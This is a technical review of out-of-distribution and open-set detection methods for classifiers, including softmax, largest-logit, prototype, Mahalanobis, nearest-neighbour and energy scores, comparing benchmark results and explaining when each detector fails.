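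Vaze and colleagues trained a softmax classifier and two versions of ARPL on these tests. Accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with the AUROC for rejecting unknown ones. Some of this correlation probably comes from the datasets, since digits are easy both to classify and to tell from other digits. But the relationship also held on TinyImageNet alone, when they improved one classifier step by step with longer training, more varied distortions of the pictures, and other standard techniques. Its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 85.3% and its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84, and the two correlated at 0.93.

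They then tested networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. From a larger version of the database, they chose a thousand "easy" unknown classes, which are far from the known ones in its tree of categories, and a thousand "hard" ones, which are close. Across many types of network, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.63 for the easy classes and 0.88 for the hard ones. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both. One transformer model didn't fit the trend, but its earlier training had included some of the "unknown" categories.

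Finally, they gave the ordinary classifier the better training and scored inputs by its largest logit instead of its largest softmax probability. The table shows AUROCs on two of the tests and averages over all six.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, earlier published figures | 0.677 | 0.577 | 0.790 |
| ARPL with generated examples, earlier published figures | 0.910 | 0.782 | 0.930 |
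| Softmax, better training | 0.901 | 0.827 | 0.928 |
| ARPL with generated examples, better training | 0.939 | 0.825 | 0.945 |
| Largest logit, better training | 0.936 | 0.830 | 0.946 |

Softmax nearly matched the published ARPL results with better training alone. With the same improvements, ARPL and the largest logit differed by less than 0.001 on average, so ARPL's reciprocal points added almost nothing to a well-trained ordinary classifier.

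### What the largest logit keeps

Vaze and colleagues traced the advantage of logits to the length of the representation. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, representations grew longer during training, but much more for known classes than for unknown ones. Longer representations tend to produce larger logits, and softmax cancels much of this difference. Length alone, used as a score, also separated known from unknown classes well.

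This result weakens the case for prototypes, but the comparison used reciprocal points, not distance to an ordinary prototype. In a squared-distance layer, scoring by the largest logit is equivalent to scoring by the distance to the nearest prototype. Both keep information that softmax normalisation removes, and that may matter more than whether the layer has prototypes.

In an ordinary classifier, the two scores can conflict. If a representation moves far out in the direction typical of cats, its largest logit keeps rising, which suggests a more familiar input, but its distance from the average cat representation also rises, which suggests a less familiar one. Vaze and colleagues found that unknown classes have short representations, which makes this conflict less common than it could be. This finding also fits the familiarity hypothesis, that networks respond more to the absence of familiar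 features than to the presence of new ones.

On TinyImageNet with the shortest training, using the largest logit instead of softmax raised the AUROC from 0.689 to 0.696. But softmax did slightly better on a measure that also requires the accepted pictures to have the right label. Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers might therefore prefer softmax, even though it is worse at detecting unknown classes.

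### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

A network trained on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks may reject a porcupine because of the background or the style of the photograph. To test whether detectors respond to the new class itself, Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark. It contains their ImageNet splits and three other datasets, one each for types of bird, car and aircraft. For the birds, annotators had labelled 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. An unknown species counts as hard if it shares many attributes with a known one.

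On the birds, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.883 for easy species and 0.793 for hard ones, while ARPL scored 0.835 and 0.755. On ImageNet, ARPL was slightly ahead, with 0.793 and 0.740 compared with 0.787 and 0.728 for the largest logit. The unknown classes' resemblance to the known ones mattered much more than their number. Switching from the easy to the hard ImageNet classes lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06 for both methods, but increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.006.

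Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) compared OpenMax, the largest logit and several other methods on three more ImageNet splits in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. They trained some of the networks on examples from outside the known classes as well. Most methods were good at rejecting new pictures from those outside classes, but tended to do poorly on classes absent from training. OpenMax benefited from better-trained networks, but Bisgin and colleagues point out that no score computed after training can correct for a network that gives known and unknown classes overlapping representations.

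Several 2026 papers therefore try to improve the representations. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that place representations on a sphere, pull examples of the same class together and push different classes apart. It sets the amount of label smoothing separately for each example. Label smoothing trains the network to give the right class a probability below 100%. Examples that are already well separated from the strongest competing class get more smoothing, which weakens the pull towards their own class, while examples close to a competing class get less smoothing and a stronger pull.

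On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, this generally improved on the original methods, by up to 4.7% in AUROC, accuracy and a measure combining the two. Because accuracy on known classes also improved, this may be another case of the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found. Some of the underlying methods use class centres, but only in training. An ordinary linear classifier then learns to label the representations, and a separate score determines which inputs to reject.

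A method can also score well on far inputs but poorly on new classes. In *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026), Peng, Yu and colleagues vary the number of prototypes during training, adding them where examples are widely spread and removing those near other classes. They score inputs by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the data. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the method's average AUROC was 0.939 on five far datasets and 0.800 on four near ones, compared with 0.746 and 0.723 for softmax.

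When the unknown pictures came from CIFAR-10, however, this method scored 0.677 and softmax scored 0.763. CIFAR-10 pictures are the same size as the known ones and similar in style, so a detector has to rely more on what they show. The near average also includes two versions of ImageNet pictures. The AUROC was 0.960 on one set of shrunken pictures, but 0.804 on a version designed to remove traces of the shrinking. Much of the first score may therefore come from those traces rather than from what the pictures show.

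A second paper from the same group, *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), examined an earlier method that used six prototypes for each of the 100 classes. About 9% of the prototypes almost coincided with a prototype from another class, in pairs such as leopard and tiger or rose and tulip. Choosing the number of prototypes separately for each class removed all these collisions, but the average AUROC on near datasets rose only from 0.798 to 0.807. The collisions therefore seem to explain little of the difficulty with those datasets.

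A score can also combine distances with logits. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) describes one based on how well the nearest class average agrees with the logits. Its AUROC was 0.934 on African animals, third among the methods compared, and 0.951 on Swedish animals, where it came second. The best results were 0.942 and 0.978, respectively.

### Encrypted network traffic

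In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) report a test outside image classification in which prototypes did much better than softmax. Their classifier identifies applications from encrypted internet traffic. Because it can't read the content, it uses features such as the size, timing and direction of the data packets.

Sharma and colleagues left three applications out of training: Microsoft Teams, the game Teamfight Tactics and the game-streaming service GeForce Now. They tested on 25,350 flows (exchanges between two machines) from known applications and 7,509 from these three. They applied four scores to the same trained representations, so the differences come only from the scores. The table gives averages over 15 training runs.

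| Score | AUROC | Miss rate at 95% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.855 | 55.9% |
| Cosine similarity to nearest prototype | 0.929 | 35.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.935 | 32.8% |
| Energy score | 0.896 | 36.1% |

The gap is wider in the paper's text, where prototypes accepted 34% of unknown flows and softmax accepted 61%. Prototypes missed far fewer unknown flows than softmax in both sets of figures. But they only tied with Mahalanobis distance, and the miss rates typically varied by about 11 percentage points between runs.

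Sharma and colleagues conclude that distances beat softmax. But the energy score, which uses logits instead of distances, had about the same miss rate as the prototypes. None of the three better scores divides one class's score by the total for all classes. This fits the image results, where the largest logit also beat softmax.

The way researchers recorded the traffic may also have made left-out applications easier to reject. Each recording in this collection contains one application, so leaving an application out of training also leaves out its recordings. Elsewhere in the paper, the classifier's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally, was 0.992 when flows from the same recordings appeared in both training and testing. It fell to 0.567 when each recording's flows were used only for training or only for testing. Some rejections might therefore be due to an unfamiliar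 recording rather than an unfamiliar application.

Without special training that gathers each class together and pushes different classes apart, the prototype score's miss rate fell from 34.1% to 25.2%, and its AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.949. Sharma and colleagues had expected the advantage to come from this training, but their prespecified test did not support this.

The proposed explanation is geometric. The score compares directions, so the representations effectively lie on a sphere. An unknown input is likely to land near a known class's prototype if training spreads the known classes over the whole sphere, but it has more room to land far from every prototype if those classes occupy a small region. Across five versions of the model, separation between the known classes had a correlation of −0.88 with AUROC.

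Five versions are few, and they differed in more than how far apart the classes were, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Bahavan and colleagues found the opposite on images, where models rejected unknown classes better when the known classes were more compact and better dispersed. The type of unknown class may explain the difference, though neither paper tests this. An unknown bird that looks like a known species will probably land near that species however far apart the known species are, so tight clusters may help more than large gaps between them.

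### Synthetic speech

In *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026) trained a model to identify which text-to-speech system produced a recording. Each class has three or six prototypes, and each prototype comes from a small patch of a training recording, so an investigator can look up the example that a new recording resembles.

A model trained on 44 families of speech systems was tested on whether it could reject 11 others. One possible score was the raw similarity between the recording and its best-matching prototype. Another was the margin, which is that similarity minus the recording's similarity to the best match in the second-best class. The margin did substantially better in preliminary tests, but the paper gives no figures for them.

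Negroni and colleagues suggest that a recording from an unknown system tends to match several known classes weakly. In an invented example, a poor recording from a known system has a similarity of 3 to its own class and 1 to the next closest, while a recording from an unknown system has similarities of 3 and 2.8 to its two closest classes. The highest similarity is the same for both recordings, but the margin between the top two is 2 for the known system and 0.2 for the unknown one.

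Softmax, which also compares classes with one another, did worst on encrypted traffic. Which score works better probably depends on whether unknown inputs land between the known classes, as Orglmeister and colleagues suggested for their images, or far from all of them. An overseer usually won't know in advance where unknown inputs will land.

With the margin and three prototypes per class, the model had an average AUROC of 0.898 and mistakenly accepted 29.6% of recordings from unknown systems when it accepted 95% of those from known systems. Using six prototypes raised accuracy on known systems from 99.27% to 99.65% but lowered the AUROC to 0.838. Negroni and colleagues think the extra prototypes gave unknown recordings more chances to find a close match. The drop in AUROC despite higher accuracy goes against the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found, though they had noticed that the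 trend becomes less clear at very high accuracy. Negroni and colleagues didn't include an ordinary classifier in the rejection test, so we can't tell from it whether prototypes improved rejection.

Rejection rates also varied widely around these averages. With a threshold chosen on separate recordings from known systems, the three-prototype model rejected 94.2% of recordings from the unknown system MiniCPM-o-2.6 but only 2.4% of those from another, Veena. It attributed 99.7% of the Veena recordings to a single known system, Orpheus. Veena and Orpheus are built on the same type of Llama language model, and their output was so similar that the margin, which is meant to catch weak matches to several classes, almost never flagged the Veena recordings.

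## How does the Mahalanobis detector work, and when is it unreliable?

The Mahalanobis distance scales distance in each direction of representation space by how much the data varies in that direction. Euclidean distance treats every direction alike, but familiar inputs may vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another, so the same Euclidean distance can be ordinary in the first and very strange in the second.

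Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this distance:

1. Run the training examples through the trained network and record the representation $h_i$ of each.
2. Average the representations of each class $c$ to get its mean $\mu_c$, which serves as the prototype.
3. Subtract each example's class mean from its representation, and compute one covariance matrix from all $N$ differences:

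$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i \text{ in class } c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

4. For a new input with representation $h$, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

5. Flag the input if this score exceeds a threshold, usually one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

The covariance matrix describes how much the representations vary in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse divides by that variation. A developer can add the detector to an ordinary classifier without retraining it or changing its answers.

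### Two points at the same distance

Suppose representations have two dimensions and the cat class is centred on the origin. Cats have a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the cat prototype. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

$$\frac{3^2}{9}+\frac{0^2}{0.25}=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0^2}{9}+\frac{3^2}{0.25}=36$$

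so the distances are 1 and 6. If the cats follow a Gaussian distribution, about 61% of them have a Mahalanobis distance greater than 1, but only about one in 66 million has a distance greater than 6. The first point is an ordinary cat and the second almost certainly isn't one.

Dividing by a tiny variance turns small shifts into large distances. If the vertical standard deviation were 0.001, a vertical shift of 0.1 would count as a distance of 100. If the standard deviation were zero, the matrix would have no inverse. Developers therefore often add a small constant to each variance. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses 0.00001, and so does *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which applies the detector to recordings of brain activity. On those recordings, the detector was better than scores based on the network's predictions at detecting some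 distortions, such as shuffled recording channels.

As *COMBOOD* (2026) points out, adding a large constant to the variances makes the score behave almost like Euclidean distance. In the cat example, adding 100 to both variances gives squared distances of 0.083 and 0.090, so the score hardly separates the two points.

### Early results

Lee and colleagues tested the detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the plain Mahalanobis distance missed 45.5% of the house numbers, compared with 67.5% for the largest softmax probability and 13.5% for ODIN, the refined softmax detector.

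Two additions put the new detector ahead. The first slightly changes the pixels of each input to move it closer to the nearest class mean, which tends to help familiar inputs more than unfamiliar ones. The second combines distances from several layers of the network. With both, the miss rate fell to 3.6%. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, note that researchers have since moved to using only the representation just before the output layer, so the early results are weak evidence of how well the version in common use works.

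The detector assumes that the representations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justified these assumptions by pointing out that such classes would produce exactly the kind of probabilities that a softmax classifier computes. But many other distributions produce the same probabilities, so a softmax classifier's representations need not meet the assumptions. They also showed that assigning each picture to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as softmax. This supports using the means to choose between known classes, but accuracy is little evidence of how far familiar inputs stray from those means, which a detector depends on.

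### How many examples does the covariance matrix need?

The covariance matrix of a 2,048-dimensional representation has about 2.1 million distinct entries. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 5,000 per class. Estimating one matrix from all the classes uses ten times as many images as estimating a separate matrix for each class, which is a practical reason to assume a shared covariance even if the classes differ somewhat.

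With too few training examples, the detector overestimates the distances of new inputs of a familiar kind. The examples happen to vary less along some directions than familiar inputs generally do, and inverting the covariance matrix magnifies this error. For Gaussian data with $D$ dimensions and $n$ training examples, the average squared distance of these new inputs is too large by a factor of about $n/(n-D)$. With 2,000 dimensions, that factor is about 1.67 for 5,000 examples and 1.11 for 20,000.

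Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated this problem by drawing training and test points from the same 2,000-dimensional Gaussian distribution. When they estimated the matrix from 5,000 points, the test points lay so far from the model that an unfamiliar point had to be more than about 62 away to stand out, compared with about 50 when they used 20,000 points. A threshold set on training examples would therefore be far too strict for new inputs, so developers need separate familiar data to set it.

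In another simulation, with two classes of 1,000 training points each, the AUROC fell to about 0.5. This is an extreme case because 2,000 points are slightly too few for a 2,000-dimensional covariance matrix to have a true inverse. Performance improved with 10,000 points per class.

High dimension makes detection harder even if the covariance matrix is exactly right. Suppose an input is shifted by eight standard deviations in one direction and otherwise varies like familiar data. The shift would be easy to detect if that were the only dimension. With 2,000 dimensions, it adds 64 to a squared distance that averages 2,000 for familiar inputs and has a standard deviation of about 63, so the AUROC would be only about 0.76.

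Maciejewski and colleagues found that no distance was always best on real images. Correcting for spread made the detector worse for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, where Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance had an AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.874 for Euclidean distance. The correction helped for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, where Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.752 for Euclidean distance.

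But a shortage of examples can't explain every failure. ImageNet has more than a million training images, and many networks trained on it have only about a thousand dimensions before the output layer. For these networks, the factor $n/(n-D)$ is almost exactly 1, yet the detector still works well on some and badly on others.

### The NINCO test

Comparing ImageNet detectors requires test images that contain no objects from ImageNet's thousand classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the commonly used test sets and found that many did contain such objects. The share was 59.5% for Places, a set of scenes, and 53.4% and 41.6% for the easy and hard ImageNet splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. A good network may recognise one of these objects in the background, which the benchmark then counts as a miss, so the AUROCs that Vaze and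 colleagues reported on those splits probably understate how well the detectors work.

The three researchers built a cleaner test set called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves.

On NINCO, Müller and Hein compared two networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, and a vision transformer (ViT) 84.5%. A Mahalanobis detector set to accept 95% of familiar pictures missed 58.2% of the unfamiliar ones when it used SwinV2-B, but only 31.3% when it used the ViT. This pair shows that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a Mahalanobis detector will work, even though Vaze and colleagues had found that more accurate classifiers tend to reject unknown classes better.

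An average miss rate also hides large differences between classes. The best combination of network and detector in tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues was a ViT with Mahalanobis distance, but it still missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they mistake for bagels. Another ViT, trained with a larger set of labels that included fur seals, correctly identified 92% of the same seals, so the pictures contained enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions.

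### Testing the two assumptions

Müller and Hein tested both assumptions and found that SwinV2-B violates them much more than the ViT does. If each class were Gaussian, the lengths of its representations would vary little, because a squared length is a sum of many contributions (1,024 for SwinV2-B) whose fluctuations largely cancel out. The lengths varied about as much as expected for Gaussian classes in the ViT, but far more in SwinV2-B, both within and between classes.

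To test the shared covariance, they measured how much each class's variance differs from the shared variance, averaged over all directions. The mean squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT. The square roots of these values give the typical difference, about 51% for SwinV2-B and 22% for the ViT.

When all classes share one covariance matrix, the detector overestimates the spread of compact classes and can miss unfamiliar inputs near them. It also underestimates the spread of widely scattered classes, so familiar inputs from those classes set off false alarms. With SwinV2-B, the false alarms on ordinary ImageNet pictures came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about 920 if they had fallen at random. An overseer would therefore see inputs from the same classes flagged repeatedly, while the overall false-alarm rate stayed at 5%.

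### Why black images pass

The length of a representation strongly affects its Mahalanobis score. In SwinV2-B, short representations tended to get small distances whether or not the picture was familiar. To check that length was responsible, Müller and Hein rescaled the representations of the NINCO images without changing their directions. The detector flagged every image as unfamiliar when they doubled the lengths and flagged none when they halved them. It also accepted a vector of zeros as familiar, although such a vector carries no information about any picture.

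The detector is meant to accept only inputs near a class mean, but it can accept the zero vector because distances are large in high dimensions. The training examples have an average squared distance of exactly $D$ from their own class means, because each of the $D$ directions contributes 1 on average. For SwinV2-B, $D$ is 1,024, so familiar inputs are typically about 32 units from the mean, and the threshold has to be at least that high to let most of them pass. The zero vector passes if any class mean lies within the threshold distance of the origin. It can be closer to a mean than almost any real picture is, but a detector that flags only large distances will not flag an input for being unusually close.

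Alongside NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues created 17 "unit tests", each with 400 simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images. With a ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every completely black, white or grey image, while a detector using the largest softmax probability rejected them all. The Mahalanobis detector failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 networks.

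Plain images contain little for a network to respond to, so they often produce short representations. A broken camera or a covered lens, for example, could easily produce such images. A person looking at them would see the problem at once, but the detector wouldn't alert anyone.

With the largest logit, shorter representations look less familiar instead. This suited the CIFAR-10 network that Vaze and colleagues studied, but Müller and Hein found that unfamiliar natural images, such as those in NINCO, often have longer representations than ImageNet images. The length of a representation is therefore not a dependable sign of unfamiliarity across networks.

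### Scaling representations to unit length

*Mahalanobis++* addresses this problem by dividing every representation by its length before estimating the means and the covariance matrix, and doing the same to the representation of each new input. The detector then compares only directions and still needs no retraining.

Scaling the representations reduced the average miss rate on five unfamiliar datasets for 41 of 44 ImageNet networks. SwinV2-B's miss rate on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The best result on NINCO was 18.4%, from a large ConvNeXtV2 network that had missed 34.6% without scaling. The scaled representations also fitted the detector's assumptions better. In SwinV2-B, the mean squared difference between class variances and the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and false alarms were spread across 728 classes instead of 634.

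Scaling also solved the problem with plain images on the networks that Müller and Hein highlight. SwinV2-B had failed 10 of the 17 unit tests and a ViT trained with captions had failed 14, but both passed all 17 after scaling.

Two of the three networks that got worse with scaling were ViTs trained with the recipe that had done well before. On NINCO, the miss rate of the ViT described above rose from 31.3% to 35.7%. Its representations already had fairly uniform lengths, so scaling had little to correct and may have removed some useful information.

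Scaling discards the length of each representation, as cosine distance does, but it improved detection for most networks because the plain detector used length poorly. Flagging unusually short representations separately would require little extra computation and could help detect a covered camera.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, looked for a compromise between keeping length and discarding it. They divide each representation $h$ by a power of its length:

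$$\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the representation unchanged, and $\beta=1$ gives it unit length. Values in between reduce differences in length without removing them. Across 12 networks, the average miss rate was 37.2% with $\beta=0$, 36.0% with $\beta=1$, and 35.3% with $\beta$ chosen separately for each network.

They choose $\beta$ using the product of two measurements, both made only on familiar data. The first is the number of independent directions in which neighbouring representations vary. The second is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Networks with a lower product tended to have better Mahalanobis detectors.

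That could help a developer compare networks before any unfamiliar inputs arrive. It has less theory behind it as a way to choose $\beta$. The rule is to choose $\beta$ at a pronounced turning point in the product, which may be a peak in one network and a trough in another. The choice of network also mattered much more than the scaling. Even with $\beta$ chosen by this rule, miss rates ranged from 25.3% to 45.5%.

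### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Plain Mahalanobis distance often does poorly on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data, even when it detects very different ones well. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar pictures stood out from familiar ones in the 120 directions where the representations varied most, but looked the same in the remaining directions. The detector adds up distances across all directions, so the uninformative ones can obscure the difference.

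Their solution is to fit one more Gaussian distribution to all the training data, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the squared distance to it:

$$\text{relative distance to class } k = \text{distance to class } k - \text{distance to all the data}$$

In directions where the classes don't differ, the class distribution and the overall distribution are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel. In the CIFAR experiment, this cancellation raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810, slightly above the 0.801 from using the largest softmax probability as the score.

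The relative distance was also more stable during training. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, a DNA sequence classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis detector fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative version's AUROC improved, ending at 0.690. A team that checked a plain Mahalanobis detector early and then kept improving the classifier could lose most of the detector's value without realising it.

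Fine-tuning a network on the familiar classes can remove the relative distance's advantage over the plain distance. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, using the relative distance raised a pretrained ViT's AUROC from 0.672 to 0.799. After fine-tuning, the plain distance scored 0.944 and the relative distance 0.931. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves fewer uninformative directions for the subtraction to cancel.

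The subtraction can also hide strange inputs. If an input lies 50 standard deviations away in a direction where the classes don't differ, it adds 2,500 to both squared distances, and the relative score stays about the same. Low-variance directions can also be informative. With one ViT, Janiak and colleagues detected unfamiliar inputs best when they used mostly those directions. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) instead adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically, and reports better detection of near inputs with both the plain and the relative distance.

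### Using the distances to every class

The detectors described so far use only the smallest distance. Kim and Yoon (2026) observed in *MahaVar* that a familiar input tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances have high variance across classes. An unfamiliar input tends to be fairly far from every class, so the variance is lower. Their score uses unit-length representations and combines this variance with the smallest distance. Like softmax, the variance alone would miss anything that adds the same amount to every class's distance.

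MahaVar had the best average results among the methods tested on ImageNet, across three types of network. Its theory assumes that the class means are all equally far apart. A thousand class means can meet that condition only in a space with at least 999 dimensions. The ViT tested has 768, and Kim and Yoon acknowledge that the difference in variance is smaller for that model.

### Nearest neighbours

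A detector can also avoid the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that the representations of each class failed a statistical test for a Gaussian distribution. Their detector stores the training examples' representations, scaled to unit length, and measures the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest stored example. An input counts as familiar if at least $k$ training examples are close to it, whatever shape the class has.

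On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this method missed 54.7% of unfamiliar pictures on average, compared with 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. Storing a random 1% of the training examples was enough, with a miss rate of 54.3%.

The comparison favours the nearest-neighbour method, though, because only that method used scaled representations. Scaling matters to nearest neighbours too, and in one test on a specially trained ResNet-50 it lowered their miss rate by 61 percentage points. When Sun and colleagues scaled the representations for both methods on that network, nearest neighbours still did better, missing 38.5% compared with 63.2% for the Mahalanobis detector.

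Müller and Hein got a different result with a similarly trained ResNet-50 and a partly different set of unfamiliar pictures. Scaling cut the Mahalanobis detector's miss rate from 95.5% to 44.5%, slightly below the 47.0% for nearest neighbours. The table gives their average miss rates at 95% acceptance over all 44 networks.

| Detector | NINCO | Five datasets, including NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 58.9% | 52.7% |
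| Nearest neighbours | 61.5% | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 53.8% | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 42.9% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 43.2% | 38.9% |

Scaling helped more than subtracting the overall distance, and doing both was no better than scaling alone. A developer adding a distance detector to an existing image classifier should therefore probably start with the scaled version. But on NINCO it still missed more than two in five unfamiliar images on average, so the developer would need to test it on their own network and on the kinds of unfamiliar input that matter most.

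## Do energy scores do better than distances?

Distance detectors need class means, and often a covariance matrix, estimated from the training data. The energy score needs only the logits that a classifier already produces. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a replacement for the largest softmax probability. For logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ and a temperature $T$, the energy is

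$$E=-T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k/T}$$

and a higher value counts as less familiar. With $T=1$, the sum is the softmax denominator, so energy keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 6 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of −6 and −10, but their energies are −6.02 and 5.98.

Liu and colleagues show the same effect with two real pictures. A CIFAR-10 network gave a softmax confidence of 1.00 to a picture from CIFAR-10 and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, while the energies for the two pictures were −11.19 and −7.11.

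The temperature $T$ controls how much each logit contributes to the energy. As $T$ approaches zero, energy becomes minus the largest logit. When $T$ is very large, it becomes minus the average logit plus a constant, which carries little information about any one class. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher ones made detection worse, so they recommend $T=1$. At that setting, energy is always within $\log K$ of minus the largest logit, which is at most 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Energy and the largest logit therefore usually perform alike as scores.

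Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that high energy indicates a rare kind of input. Ordinary training doesn't fit a density, which weakens this argument. Adding 5 to every logit for a picture lowers its energy by 5 but leaves its class probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. Training does raise the correct class's logit relative to the others, which tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs. But the loss doesn't prevent an unfamiliar input from getting an energy just as low.

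### Energy with distance logits

In a squared-distance layer, energy does correspond to a density. Suppose the logits are $z_k=-\lVert h-c_k\rVert^2$, where $h$ is the representation and $c_k$ is the prototype of class $k$. Now imagine a mixture of $K$ equally common round Gaussians, one centred on each prototype, with a variance of ½ in every direction. In $D$ dimensions, the density of this mixture is

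$$p(h)=\frac{1}{K\pi^{D/2}}\sum_k e^{-\lVert h-c_k\rVert^2}$$

Taking minus the logarithm and rearranging gives

$$E=-\log p(h)-\log K-\frac{D}{2}\log\pi$$

The last two terms are the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy also ranks them by how improbable they are under the mixture. The mixture may not describe real familiar inputs well, and the same caveat applied to the Mahalanobis detector. Replacing the squared distance with half the squared Mahalanobis distance gives the energy of a Gaussian mixture with a shared covariance.

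The largest of these logits is minus the squared distance to the nearest prototype, so energy is within $\log K$ of that squared distance. Energy and distance are therefore almost the same detector for a distance-based output layer.

### Energy with linear logits

Most classifiers have linear output layers. A squared-distance layer has a linear equivalent with the same class probabilities, because softmax cancels $-\lVert h\rVert^2$, but the two versions have different energies:

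$$E_{\text{distance}}=\lVert h\rVert^2+E_{\text{linear}}$$

As a representation grows in a direction that raises at least one linear logit, the linear energy falls without limit, so inputs farther along that direction look more familiar.

The two prototypes at +1 and −1 show how much this matters. Their distance logits are $-(x-1)^2$ and $-(x+1)^2$, and the equivalent linear logits are $2x-1$ and $-2x-1$. The energies below were calculated from these formulas for this report and are not published results.

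| Position | Probability of the +1 class | Energy, distance logits | Energy, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.961 | 0.00 | −0.64 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 81 | −19 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 9,801 | −199 |

With distance logits, a threshold of 1 flags the two remote inputs and accepts the others. With linear logits, any threshold that flags the input at 10 also flags the one at 0.8. It would flag the input at 0 first, though that input is only ambiguous.

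Real representations may not lie that far out. But linear energy depends on their length much as the largest logit does, so it can also fail on networks that give unfamiliar inputs long representations.

### Fine-tuning with energy margins

A developer can also train the network to separate the energies of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss:

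$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{familiar}}\,[\max(0,E-m_{\text{in}})]^2+\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{outliers}}\,[\max(0,m_{\text{out}}-E)]^2$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments use $m_{\text{in}}=-23$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-5$. The penalty pushes the energy of familiar pictures below −23 and that of outliers above −5, and it is zero for pictures already past their threshold.

Fine-tuning requires many varied outliers, but they don't need labels. Liu and colleagues used web images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics processor. For CIFAR-10, it cut the average miss rate at 95% acceptance across six unfamiliar datasets from 33.0% to 3.3%, while classification accuracy stayed about the same. For CIFAR-100, the miss rate fell from 73.6% to 47.6%.

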